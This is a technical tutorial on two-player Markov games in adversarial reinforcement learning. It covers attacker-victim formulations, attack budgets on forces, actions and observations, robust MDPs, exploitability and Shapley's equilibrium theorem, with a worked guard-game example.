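# Markov games for training attacker and victim agents together

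## Two-player Markov games: states, policies and best responses

A Markov game is a mathematical model of several agents acting in a shared environment, where each agent's reward and the next state depend on what all of them do. Game theorists mostly call it a stochastic game. Markov games matter in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning where a program learns from rewards which actions to take, because many such programs act alongside other agents. For example, a self-driving car shares the road with pedestrians and other drivers, and a trading program reacts to its rivals' orders.

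Some of the other agents may want the program to fail. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, modelled that case as a Markov game between two agents, an attacker and a victim. The attacker learns to lower the victim's reward, and the victim is the agent its developers want to make robust. Researchers in robust control call the same pair the adversary and the protagonist, and language model researchers often call the victim the "defender". Developers can train the two against each other in the same run and look for the victim that does best against the strongest attacker the game allows.

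### One agent: the Markov decision process

Without the attacker, the model is a Markov decision process (MDP) with a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T$, a reward function $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma \in [0,1)$. For a walking robot, the state might hold the position and speed of every joint, and an action might set the torque on every motor. At each step, the agent observes the state $s$ and picks an action $a$. It receives the reward $R(s,a)$, and the process moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the modeller has to include anything relevant from the past in the state.

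A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. The agent wants the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

At a discount factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Littman (1994) interprets the discount factor as the probability that the game continues after the current move. He applied this interpretation in his experiments, matching a discount factor of 0.9 by giving every step of a test game a 0.1 probability of ending it in a draw. Some games have no optimal strategy without discounting, because a player can do best by postponing a risky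 move for ever.

The value $V(s)$ of a state is the expected return of an agent that starts there and acts optimally. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits the return into the reward for this step and the discounted value of wherever the agent lands:

$$V(s) = \max_{a} \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

In *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, Neyman shows that with finitely many states and actions this equation has exactly one solution. Applying the right-hand side to any two guesses at the values multiplies the largest gap between them by at most $\gamma$, so repeating the step makes every guess converge to the same values. If an agent then takes the maximising action in each state, no other policy does better from any starting state, even one that remembers the whole past or randomises. Neyman credits this result to Blackwell. An agent alone in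 an unchanging environment therefore doesn't need memory or randomisation to act optimally.

### Adding the attacker

Shapley (1953) defined the two-agent model in *Stochastic Games*, four years before MDPs, the one-agent model, appeared. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Littman brought it into machine learning in 1994. He had thought of Markov games as a generalisation of MDPs, but later conceded in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* that MDPs are really a restriction of Shapley's games.

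The phrase "adversarial reinforcement learning" also dates from this period, though it then had a looser meaning. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Uther and Veloso, 2003) is a manuscript from April 1997 that Carnegie Mellon University issued as a report in 2003. It compared learning algorithms by having two programs learn soccer on a hexagonal grid by playing each other. Both programs were trying to win, and Uther and Veloso did not plan to use one to make the other more robust.

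Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, write the attacker-victim game as

$$M = \big(S,\ (A_\alpha, A_\nu),\ \mu,\ T,\ \gamma,\ (R_\alpha, R_\nu)\big)$$

with the subscript $\alpha$ for the attacker and $\nu$ for the victim. The states and the discount factor are as before, and $\mu$ gives the probability of each starting state. Each agent now has its own set of actions and its own reward function. At every step both choose at the same moment, neither seeing the other's choice, and the pair of actions determines the rewards $R_\alpha(s,a_\alpha,a_\nu)$ and $R_\nu(s,a_\alpha,a_\nu)$ and the probabilities $T(s' \mid s,a_\alpha,a_\nu)$ of the next state. The model covers board games too, since a player whose turn it is not can simply have a single action available.

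Littman's test game illustrates the parts of a Markov game. Two players stand on a four-by-five grid, and one of them has the ball. The state records where both stand and who holds the ball. Each player chooses to move north, south, east or west, or to stand still, and the game carries out the two moves in random order. A player who walks into the other's square loses the ball to him, so standing in the right place is a good defence. A goal is worth one point and resets the board, with possession decided at random. The next state therefore depends on both players' moves and on chance.

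Most work on attackers and victims assumes a zero-sum game, in which one agent's reward is always the negative of the other's, $R_\alpha = -R_\nu$. The attacker's only aim is then to reduce the victim's reward. Czempin and Gleave chose this setting because it makes the attacker's goal obvious and because victims from other settings can be too easy to attack. An agent that has learned to cooperate for mutual gain, for example, may cooperate in ways an attacker can exploit. Gleave and colleagues add that even an optimal policy may be exploitable in a partly collaborative activity such as driving. However, as Littman acknowledged in 1994, a zero-sum model cannot represent cooperation. A real attacker may also have aims and costs of its own, which the model leaves out.

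Value now belongs to a pair of policies. If the victim follows $\pi_\nu$ and the attacker $\pi_\alpha$, the victim's expected return from state $s$ is

$$V^{\pi_\nu,\pi_\alpha}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_\nu\big(s_t, a_{\alpha,t}, a_{\nu,t}\big) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big]$$

where both agents draw their actions from their policies at each step. In a zero-sum game the attacker's value is the same number with a minus sign. There is no maximum in this formula, because once both policies are given nobody has a choice left to make. The states then form a Markov chain, a process that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities, and one can find the values by solving a system of linear equations. A statement that a victim is "worth" some return is incomplete until it names the attacker.

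### The guard game

A small game can illustrate most of this. At each step, the victim takes the left or right route, and the attacker guards one of them. If the attacker guards the route the victim takes, the victim gets 0 and the game ends. Otherwise, the victim gets 1 and the game continues. The discount factor is 0.9.

| | Attacker guards left | Attacker guards right |
|---|---|---|
| **Victim goes left** | 0, game ends | 1, game continues |
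| **Victim goes right** | 1, game continues | 0, game ends |

The game has only one state besides the end, so the victim's policy is its probability of going left, and the attacker's is its probability of guarding left. The game is zero-sum, so the attacker loses 1 whenever the victim gets through. It resembles matching pennies, the textbook game in which two players each show a coin and one of them wins if the faces match. But here the victim plays again each time it gets through, so a victim that is caught loses the current reward and all later ones.

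### Fixing one policy

Suppose that the attacker's policy does not change. From the victim's side, the attacker is then no different from weather or friction. It is one more source of chance, with fixed probabilities in each state, and the victim can average over it. The averaged transition and reward functions are

$$T_\nu(s' \mid s,a_\nu) = \sum_{a_\alpha} \pi_\alpha(a_\alpha \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s,a_\alpha,a_\nu)$$

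$$R'_\nu(s,a_\nu) = \sum_{a_\alpha} \pi_\alpha(a_\alpha \mid s)\, R_\nu(s,a_\alpha,a_\nu)$$

The left-hand sides no longer depend on the attacker's action. Together with the original states, the victim's actions and the discount factor, these two functions define an ordinary MDP, so any single-agent method applies. The same holds with the roles exchanged. Gleave and colleagues froze the victim and treated it as part of the attacker's environment, arguing that developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then stop changing it.

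Uther and Veloso give a numerical example of the averaging. In one state, the learner can make move A or B, and its opponent can make X, Y or Z. The learner has an estimate of its return for each combination of moves and a count of how often the opponent has made each move in that state.

| Opponent's move | How often | Learner's return from A | Learner's return from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20% | 500 | 175 |
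| Y | 30% | 150 | 450 |
| Z | 50% | 375 | 200 |
| **Average** | | **332.5** | **270** |

Move A is better against this opponent, although B would be much better if Y were more common. The averages are accurate only if the estimated frequencies are, and in Uther and Veloso's experiments the opponent was also learning, so the frequencies drifted while the learner was estimating them. Bowling and Veloso (2000), in *An Analysis of Stochastic Game Theory for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, identify this as the basic difficulty of learning among other learners, because each agent's environment changes whenever another agent changes its behavior. The reduction to an MDP is exact only while the opponent's policy is fixed and depends only on the current state.

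### Best responses

A best response is a policy that earns the most against a given, unchanging opponent. Bowling and Veloso define it for games with one state, as the set of all strategies that are optimal when the other players' strategies are given. In a Markov game, a victim policy $\pi_\nu$ is a best response to $\pi_\alpha$ if

$$V^{\pi_\nu,\pi_\alpha}(s) \ge V^{\pi,\pi_\alpha}(s) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and every victim policy } \pi$$

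This is the condition for an optimal policy in the MDP that the victim faces when the attacker's policy is fixed, so Neyman's theorem also applies here. In a finite game with a fixed opponent, a best response always exists, and at least one is deterministic, even if the opponent randomises.

In the guard game, take an attacker that always guards left. The victim's decision process has one state and two actions: left pays 0 and ends the game, right pays 1 and leaves the victim where it was. The Bellman equation becomes $V = \max(0,\ 1 + 0.9V)$, whose solution is 10. Adding up the rewards of a victim that goes right for ever gives the same answer:

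$$1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.9} = 10$$

Going right for ever is therefore the best response, and any departure from it costs something. A victim that goes right five times and then left earns about 4.1. The shrinking gap in Neyman's proof is easy to see here as well. Starting from a guess of 0, repeated use of the equation gives 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, and the distance to 10 falls by a tenth each time. (Neyman multiplies all returns by one minus the discount factor, which turns the 10 into a 1, the victim's reward per step. Papers differ on this, and it changes no comparison between policies.)

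Few games of practical interest allow such a calculation. The attacker in Gleave and colleagues' setting could observe the victim's actions but could not inspect its policy, so even with complete knowledge of the game's physics it could not have computed the averaged transition function and had to learn by playing. Gleave and colleagues froze simulated humanoid robots that had trained for at least 680 million timesteps, then trained attackers against them for 20 million. The results show that a best response to one particular opponent can be a strange way to play. In one game, the victim has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. An ordinary blocker stopped it in 47% of episodes, while the trained attacker stopped it in 86% without ever standing up, by lying in positions that disrupted the victim's control policy.

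These attackers also only approximated a best response. Czempin and Gleave note that deep reinforcement learning, which stores the policy in a neural network, can get stuck at a policy that no small change improves, and that the network may be unable to represent the optimal policy. Apart from sampling error, the damage a trained attacker does is therefore a lower bound on the damage a true best response would do.

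The victim's return of 10 in the guard game depends entirely on the attacker's habit. If the attacker starts guarding right, a victim that always goes right is caught at the first step. Littman observes that many Markov games have no policy that is best against every opponent, and that game theorists therefore judge each policy by its return against the opponent most damaging to it. Czempin and Gleave note that in a zero-sum game, two policies that are each optimal by that standard form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each is a best response to the other.

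## What the attacker is allowed to change

The most damaging attacker depends on what attackers can do, so anyone who builds an attacker-victim game has to decide which parts of it the attacker may change, and by how much. The attack budget is the limit on how much, such as a maximum force, a maximum error in a sensor reading, or a maximum share of steps on which the attacker has control. Five constructions recur in the literature.

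### Forces and physical parameters

A robot trained in simulation can fail in the real world because the simulator had its mass or the friction of the floor slightly wrong. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, start from the idea that such an error acts like an extra force. Higher friction, for instance, resembles a push at the points of contact against the direction of motion. They therefore trained simulated robots beside an attacker that pushes them. Both agents see the true state and act at the same moment, and the victim's problem is

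$$\max_{\pi_\nu}\min_{\pi_\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t R_\nu(s_t,a_{\alpha,t},a_{\nu,t})\Big], \qquad s_{t+1}\sim T(\cdot\mid s_t,a_{\alpha,t},a_{\nu,t}), \qquad \lVert a_{\alpha,t}\rVert\le F$$

where $F$ is the largest force the attacker may use. This is the ordinary two-player Markov game, with a force as the attacker's action.

The designer also chooses where the attacker applies force. Pinto and colleagues let the attacker push both feet of a two-legged walker and the single foot of a hopper. In a task where the victim balances a pole by moving a cart along a line, the attacker pushed the pole in two dimensions. The attacker can thus have powers that the victim lacks. Pinto and colleagues thought it naive to give both the same controls, and compared the result to a student and an instructor fighting over a dual-control car. They also suggested letting the attacker change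 the friction or the robot's mass during an episode.

### The victim's own actions

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, did give the attacker the victim's controls, but only in part. In their probabilistic version, the attacker takes over completely for one step with probability $\epsilon$, so the robot draws its action from a mixture of the two policies:

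$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a\mid s) = (1-\epsilon)\,\pi_\nu(a\mid s) + \epsilon\,\pi_\alpha(a\mid s)$$

In their noisy version, the attacker has a little control at every step, and the robot executes a blend of the two actions:

$$a = (1-\epsilon)\,a_\nu + \epsilon\,a_\alpha$$

Tessler and colleagues compare the first to a sudden push on the robot, and the second to a constant interfering force, such as the pull of extra weight. Both agents see the true state. The attacker's budget is $\epsilon$.

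The probabilistic and noisy versions have similar formulas but are different games. In the probabilistic version, only one agent's action takes effect at each step, so neither agent gains by guessing the other's action. Tessler and colleagues prove that the victim then always has a deterministic optimal policy. In the noisy version, the two actions are combined, so an agent does gain by guessing the other's action.

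Suppose a motor accepts any action between −1 and 1, the victim earns the square of whatever the motor executes, and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. If the victim always plays 1, the attacker plays −1, so the motor executes 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the victim earns 0.64 per step. If the victim instead flips a coin between 1 and −1, the attacker cannot tell which way to push, so its best choice is 0 and the victim earns 0.81 per step. Tessler and colleagues nevertheless used deterministic neural-network policies for both versions, although they acknowledge this is suboptimal for the noisy one.

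### The victim's observations

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) let the attacker falsify what the victim sees, but not directly change the environment or the victim's actions. They named this model a state-adversarial Markov decision process. At each step, the attacker sees the true state $s$ and picks a false state $\hat s$ from a permitted set $B(s)$. The victim draws its action from $\pi_\nu(a\mid\hat s)$, but the next state depends on that action and the true state $s$. Similarly, a car with a wrong GPS reading steers by the reading, but its true position determines whether it hits a wall.

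The set $B(s)$ is the budget. For robots, it usually contains every state whose coordinates are each within a distance $d$ of the true ones. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) uses this limit, as does most related work.

Against a fixed victim, the attacker again faces an ordinary MDP, here with the false states as its actions. The victim's value under the strongest attacker satisfies

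$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \sum_{a}\pi_\nu(a\mid \hat s)\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde V(s')\Big]$$

and repeated use of this equation finds it, as in the single-agent case.

Small changes to what the victim observes can be very damaging. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained neural-network attackers against simulated robots whose policies were frozen. A running robot called HalfCheetah scored 7,117 undisturbed and 5,486 when random noise shifted each coordinate of its observations by up to 0.15. A trained attacker with the same limit reduced the score to −660 by making the robot run the wrong way.

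### Why observation attacks are the awkward case

In the other constructions, fixing the attacker leaves the victim with an ordinary MDP, because the victim still sees the true state. When the attacker falsifies observations, two different states can produce the same observation, and the victim cannot tell which one it is in. The victim then faces a partially observable MDP (POMDP), a much harder problem in which the best policy usually depends on past observations.

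Zhang and colleagues illustrated this in 2021 with a small grid containing a target and some traps. The attacker could report any cell next to the true one. It repeatedly led a victim that was optimal without an attacker into a trap. The researchers then fixed that attacker and ran a POMDP solver, which found a policy with eight internal memory states that reached the target almost as well as if there were no attacker. However, this policy only had to beat one unchanging attacker. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) addresses the harder problem where the victim can use its memory and the attacker can respond. It presents an algorithm for finding approximate equilibria, which it describes as the first for victims with memory.

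A victim without memory may have no best policy when an attacker falsifies its view of the state. Zhang and colleagues proved this in 2020 for a single victim, and *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) extended the result to teams. In its State-Adversarial Markov Game, several agents share a reward, and a separate attacker falsifies each agent's view of the state.

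Their counterexample has two agents, two states and two actions. In state 1 the agents earn 1 if their actions match, and in state 2 they earn 1 if their actions differ. Matching moves them to the other state, and differing keeps them where they are. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no attackers, they can earn 100 from either state by matching in state 1 and differing in state 2. But each attacker may show its agent either state. If the attackers swap the two, this policy earns nothing. The agents can protect themselves by behaving the same way whichever state they see:

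| Policy | Return from state 1 | Return from state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always differ | 0 | 100 |
| Always match | 50.25 | 49.75 |
| Choose at random | 50 | 50 |

No policy is best from both state 1 and state 2. To earn 100 from state 2, the agents must choose different actions from each other whatever the attackers show them, but agents that always do this earn nothing from state 1. Han and colleagues show that, for the same reason, a Nash equilibrium that holds in every state can fail to exist.

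They propose a weaker goal, which is to maximise the worst-case return averaged over the possible starting states:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\chi}\ \sum_{s_0}\Pr(s_0)\,V^{\pi,\chi}(s_0)$$

where $\pi$ stands for the agents' policies and $\chi$ for the attackers'. With finitely many states and actions, some policy always achieves this maximum. The price is that the answer depends on where episodes begin. Agents that always start in state 2 should always differ, yet from state 1 that is the worst policy in the table. If the two starts are equally likely, all three policies average exactly 50.

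*Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) suggests a different standard. A policy is acceptable if, from every starting state, its worst-case return is close to the best worst-case return any policy could achieve. In Han and colleagues' game, agents choosing at random would fall short of that best return by roughly 50 from state 2.

### A second agent in a shared world

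Often an attacker can't touch the victim's sensors or motors. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, give the example of air traffic control, where tampering with a radar would take a break-in but anyone could fly a drone near it. The attacker then controls another agent in the victim's world and solves

$$\min_{\pi_\alpha}\ V^{\pi_\nu,\pi_\alpha}(s)$$

over all policies available to that agent. Gleave and colleagues' robots that won by lying on the ground belong here. The equations are the same as for an attacker that applies forces. The difference is that the designer no longer invents the attacker's actions, because the second agent's body or the rules of the game already fix them. The attacker can still influence what the victim observes, but only by really changing the world. Liu and colleagues add that the game is zero-sum even if the two agents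 were partners before the attack, since the attacker now wants only to lower the victim's return.

They also consider an attacker with partial control, such as a hijacker who meets resistance. The second agent has a normal policy $\hat\pi_\alpha$, and at each step it follows the attacker's policy $\tilde\pi_\alpha$ only with probability $\epsilon$:

$$\pi_\alpha(\cdot\mid s) = (1-\epsilon)\,\hat\pi_\alpha(\cdot\mid s)+\epsilon\,\tilde\pi_\alpha(\cdot\mid s)$$

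The attacker has full control when $\epsilon = 1$. The formula is the same as in Tessler and colleagues' probabilistic game, except that the attacker interrupts the victim's neighbour instead of the victim. Because the victim's and neighbour's actions combine at every step, this game lacks the property that made Tessler and colleagues' game easy to solve.

A small budget also makes an attack harder to notice. Some states look suspicious even in a single image, such as a humanoid robot lying on the floor. Liu and colleagues prove that partial control changes the distribution of visited states by at most $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, measured as the sum of absolute differences over all states. This sum can never exceed 2, so at a discount factor of 0.99 the bound is uninformative once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 0.01.

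### How much can partial control cost the victim?

For rewards between 0 and 1 and a victim that doesn't change its policy, Liu and colleagues bound the loss:

$$\big|V^{\pi_\nu,\hat\pi_\alpha}-V^{\pi_\nu,\pi_\alpha}\big| \le \frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The square in the bound comes from two factors of $1/(1-\gamma)$. A single takeover can reduce the victim's return by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, the most reward it could still collect. The attacker can take over with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, and the discounted number of steps is also $1/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying these gives $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, half of the published bound.

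With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, the victim can earn at most 100 and the bound on its loss is $20{,}000\,\epsilon$. The bound is informative only when $\epsilon$ is below 0.005, meaning the attacker has control on fewer than one step in 200. Above that, the victim could lose everything without exceeding the bound. Liu and colleagues warn that the bound may be loose when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

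The guard game offers a test. Raise its discount factor to 0.99, and suppose that the guard normally watches the left route and the victim always goes right, earning 100. With probability $\epsilon$ at each step, an attacker makes the guard watch the right route, and the victim is out. Its loss is

$$\frac{\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\epsilon)}$$

| Share of steps controlled, $\epsilon$ | Liu and colleagues' bound | Actual loss, out of 100 |
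|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 20 | 9.1 |
| 0.005 | 100 | 33.4 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 50.3 |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 91.7 |

For very small budgets, the bound is too high by a factor of about two, so the square in it reflects a real danger. In this game, control of one step in a hundred is enough to halve the victim's return, although Liu and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs a sufficiently large budget to do serious damage. The loss is this large because the game ends when the guard catches the victim. If the victim lost only that step's reward when caught and play continued, the same attacker would reduce the victim's return by 1 out of 100. The bound is the same for both games because it depends only on $\epsilon$ and $\gamma$. To judge how dangerous partial control is, a developer first needs to know whether the victim can recover from a bad step.

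Zhang and colleagues' 2020 bound for observation attacks has the same weakness. It multiplies the largest change that a false state can make to the victim's action probabilities by a factor that also grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. At a discount factor of 0.99, with rewards between 0 and 1, this bound too exceeds the largest possible loss when that change is above about 0.005. Zhang and colleagues used it mainly to justify training victims whose behavior changes little between neighboring states.

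### Uncertain transitions

Operations researchers developed a similar model without an attacker. In a robust MDP, the modeller doesn't know the transition function exactly, only that it lies in some uncertainty set $\mathcal U$, and looks for the policy with the best worst case:

$$\max_{\pi_\nu}\ \min_{T\in\,\mathcal U}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes a robust Markov decision process as a game against an adversarial "nature" that picks the transitions. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) describes the uncertainty set as the adversary's action set.

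The match with a Markov game depends on a condition called rectangularity, which means that nature's choice in one state does not restrict its choice in another. If nature also chooses separately for each action, it can respond to what the victim does, so the players take turns. If it chooses once per state, it and the victim move simultaneously. A later introduction, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), pairs the two cases with these two kinds of stochastic game. *Beyond discounted returns* shows that, for discounted returns, nature is no more dangerous with memory than without it, provided that the victim can also use memory.

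A robot whose mass is constant but unknown violates the condition, since the same mass applies in every state. Treating the set as rectangular allows a different mass at every step, so the resulting policy is safe for every constant mass in the range but may be more cautious than necessary. Pinto and colleagues' attacker raises the same problem, because it can push in a different direction at every step, while a real modelling error is usually more consistent.

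Attackers that control a second agent fit the robust MDP framework well. Each attacker policy gives the victim a different averaged transition function and can also change its rewards. Together, these transition functions form an uncertainty set in which the choice in each state is independent of the choices in other states. Tessler and colleagues show that their probabilistic game is also a robust MDP, with an uncertainty set defined by a single number, $\epsilon$. They count this as an advantage because specifying an uncertainty set by hand is difficult, but they concede that such a set cannot represent every kind of disturbance. Observation attacks do not fit, because the victim in a robust MDP sees the true state.

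### Choosing the budget

With a budget of zero, all of these games become ordinary single-agent training, and a budget well above zero can have the same effect. In the guard game, suppose again that the guard normally watches the left route and that the attacker can redirect it with probability $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is at most one half, the right route is at least as safe as the left, so the victim's best policy is to go right every time. It would have learned the same policy without an attacker, and an attacker with full control catches it at the first step. The victim has a reason to vary its route only when $\epsilon$ exceeds one half.

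At the other extreme, if the guard can watch both routes at once, every victim policy earns 0, so the rewards don't distinguish good policies from bad ones. Pinto and colleagues note that an unreasonably strong attacker can always prevent the victim from completing its task, and that very large forces make learning unstable. An observation attacker with no limit on $B(s)$ can show the victim the same reading in every state, so the victim can't use its observations to tell states apart.

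Useful budgets lie in between, and researchers mostly find them by trial. Tessler and colleagues trained a simulated hopper with five values of $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.2, then tested it without an attacker at body masses not used in training. Values between 0.1 and 0.15 worked best in the probabilistic version, while the noisy version showed no clear pattern. They then used 0.1 for other robots, and training with an attacker beat ordinary training in most cases. However, the probabilistic version did worse than ordinary training at balancing a pole on a cart. They suggest that settings tuned on the hopper may not suit this task, or that the attacker was too strong for the victim to keep the pole up.

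## Equilibrium as the definition of a robust victim

Once the designer has fixed the attacker's powers, the word "robust" can have an exact meaning. A victim's worst-case return is its return against the attacker that hurts it most, and the most robust victim is the one whose worst-case return is highest. Liu and colleagues express this as the exploitability of a victim policy:

$$\mathrm{Expl}(\pi_\nu) = -\min_{\pi_\alpha} V^{\pi_\nu,\pi_\alpha}$$

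Here $\pi_\alpha$ ranges over every policy within the attack budget, and $V$ is the victim's return averaged over starting states. Lower exploitability is better. A victim that earns 5 against its strongest attacker has an exploitability of −5, and one that earns 0 has an exploitability of 0. Other papers subtract the victim's worst-case return from the highest worst-case return any victim could achieve, so a perfectly robust victim scores 0.

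Measuring the exploitability of one fixed victim is a single-agent problem. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proves this for attacks on states, observations, actions and rewards, and shows that the attacker can plan its best attack in polynomial time. Finding the least exploitable victim is harder, because changing the victim can change which attacker harms it most.

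The usual route to that victim is the Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies $(\pi_\nu^*,\pi_\alpha^*)$ that are best responses to each other. In a zero-sum game, this means that

$$V^{\pi_\nu^*,\pi_\alpha^*} \ge V^{\pi_\nu,\pi_\alpha^*}\ \text{ for every } \pi_\nu, \qquad V^{\pi_\nu^*,\pi_\alpha^*} \le V^{\pi_\nu^*,\pi_\alpha}\ \text{ for every } \pi_\alpha$$

The second inequality points the other way because the attacker wants $V$ to be low.

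### Shapley's theorem

Shapley proved in 1953 that every discounted zero-sum Markov game with finitely many states and actions has such an equilibrium. *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) works through the proof, which resembles the one for the Bellman equation but uses the value of a small game in place of the maximum over actions.

The small game is a matrix game, which lasts one step. The victim picks a row, the attacker picks a column at the same moment, and the victim earns the entry $B_{ij}$ where they meet. Let $x$ be the victim's probabilities over the rows and $y$ the attacker's over the columns. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem,

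$$\max_x \min_y \sum_{i,j} x_i B_{ij}\, y_j \;=\; \min_y \max_x \sum_{i,j} x_i B_{ij}\, y_j$$

On the left, the victim commits to its probabilities first and the attacker responds, while on the right the attacker commits first. The order makes no difference as long as both may randomise, and both sides then equal the minimax value of the game, $\mathrm{val}[B]$.

A Markov game continues after each step, so the matrix for a state has to include what the rest of the game is worth. Suppose that $V$ is a guess at the value of every state. Shapley's operator $\Psi$ replaces the guess for each state with the value of a matrix game:

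$$(\Psi V)(s) = \mathrm{val}_{a_\nu,a_\alpha}\Big[R_\nu(s,a_\alpha,a_\nu)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a_\alpha,a_\nu)\,V(s')\Big]$$

Sorin's *The Operator Approach to Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* describes this as playing the game once and adding the guess for the state the agents reach.

The operator is a contraction, meaning it brings any two guesses closer together. If two guesses differ by at most $d$ in every state, the matrix entries they produce differ by at most $\gamma d$, because only the future part of an entry depends on the guess. The value of a matrix game cannot change by more than its entries do, since a victim that keeps its old probabilities loses at most $\gamma d$ whatever the attacker does. The new guesses are therefore within $\gamma d$ of each other. As with the Bellman equation, applying the operator repeatedly makes every starting guess converge to a single solution,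 $V^*=\Psi V^*$.

In Shapley's games, every pair of actions had at least some fixed probability $p>0$ of ending the game, and the proof used $1-p$ in place of a discount factor $\gamma$.

The last step is to show that the agents can actually secure $V^*$. Let the victim play, in each state, its best probabilities for the matrix game built from $V^*$. Whatever the attacker does, the victim's expected reward plus the discounted $V^*$ of the next state is then at least $V^*(s)$. Chaining this over $t$ steps gives

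$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\gamma^k r_k+\gamma^t V^*(s_t)\Big]\ \ge\ V^*(s_0)$$

and the last term inside the brackets vanishes as $t$ grows. The victim therefore earns at least $V^*$. The same argument with the roles reversed shows that the attacker can hold it to $V^*$, so the two policies form a Nash equilibrium. Both policies are stationary, meaning that they depend only on the current state. Neither agent could do better with memory, because the argument lets the opponent choose its action at each step in any way it likes. Unlike an agent on its own, however, both may need to randomise.

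### The guard game solved

The guard game has one state, so a guess is a single number $v$. The matrix game is

| | Attacker guards left | Attacker guards right |
|---|---|---|
| **Victim goes left** | 0 | 1 + 0.9*v* |
| **Victim goes right** | 1 + 0.9*v* | 0 |

Each agent's best choice is to pick the two routes with equal probability, as in matching pennies. The victim then gets through half the time, so the value of the matrix is $(1+0.9v)/2$. The true value solves

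$$v=\frac{1+0.9v}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v=\frac{1}{1.1}\approx 0.909$$

Applied repeatedly to a guess of 0, Shapley's operator gives 0.5, then 0.725, then 0.826. The distance to 0.909 falls by 55% each time, much more than the 10% that the proof guarantees, because the game ends half the time at each step.

A victim that always goes right earns 10 against a guard that always watches left, so 0.909 looks poor by comparison. The table compares victims that differ in their probability of going right.

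| Probability of going right | Return if the guard always watches left | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 60% | 1.30 | 0.63 |
| 80% | 2.86 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 4.74 | 0.11 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 |

The more the victim exploits this guard's habit, the easier the victim becomes to exploit. The equilibrium victim earns 0.91 against every guard, so no guard can make it do worse, but it also gains nothing from a guard's mistakes. In other games, an equilibrium victim can earn more than the game's value when the attacker plays badly.

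### What the equilibrium guarantees

Joining the two conditions for a Nash equilibrium gives the saddle-point inequality:

$$V^{\pi_\nu,\pi_\alpha^*}\ \le\ V^{\pi_\nu^*,\pi_\alpha^*}\ \le\ V^{\pi_\nu^*,\pi_\alpha} \qquad\text{for every } \pi_\nu \text{ and } \pi_\alpha$$

*PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) interprets the equilibrium as a security guarantee. In its scenario, a company releases a game-playing agent, and an attacker then trains an opponent to beat it. If the agent plays $\pi_\nu^*$, no opponent can push its return below the equilibrium value, which is the right half of the inequality. The left half means that no other victim can guarantee a higher return, because $\pi_\alpha^*$ holds every victim to that value or less. The equilibrium victim therefore has the lowest possible exploitability.

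The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the victim's full policy, as long as the random draws stay secret. A guard that could predict each coin flip would catch the victim at the first step.

A Nash equilibrium is also more than a developer needs. As Liu and colleagues point out, it makes the attacker unexploitable too, and nobody defending the victim cares about that. Pair the evenly mixing victim with a guard that always watches left. This is not an equilibrium, since the victim could switch to always going right and earn 10. But the victim is exactly as robust as before. (Guo and colleagues do want both halves, because they aim to produce a robust policy for each player.)

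A finite zero-sum game can have several equilibria, but they all give the victim the same expected return. The victim's policy from any one of them guarantees at least that expected return whatever the attacker does, so the developer doesn't need to know which equilibrium the attacker has in mind.

### When it matters who commits first

Moving second never hurts in a zero-sum game, so the best return the victim can guarantee itself (max-min) is at most the lowest return the attacker can hold it to (min-max). The minimax theorem makes the two equal, but only if both agents can randomise freely. Suppose the guard game allows only deterministic policies. If the victim commits first, the guard watches its route and the victim earns 0. If the guard commits first, the victim takes the other route and earns 10. No pair of deterministic policies is an equilibrium, because one of the agents can always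 do better by switching routes.

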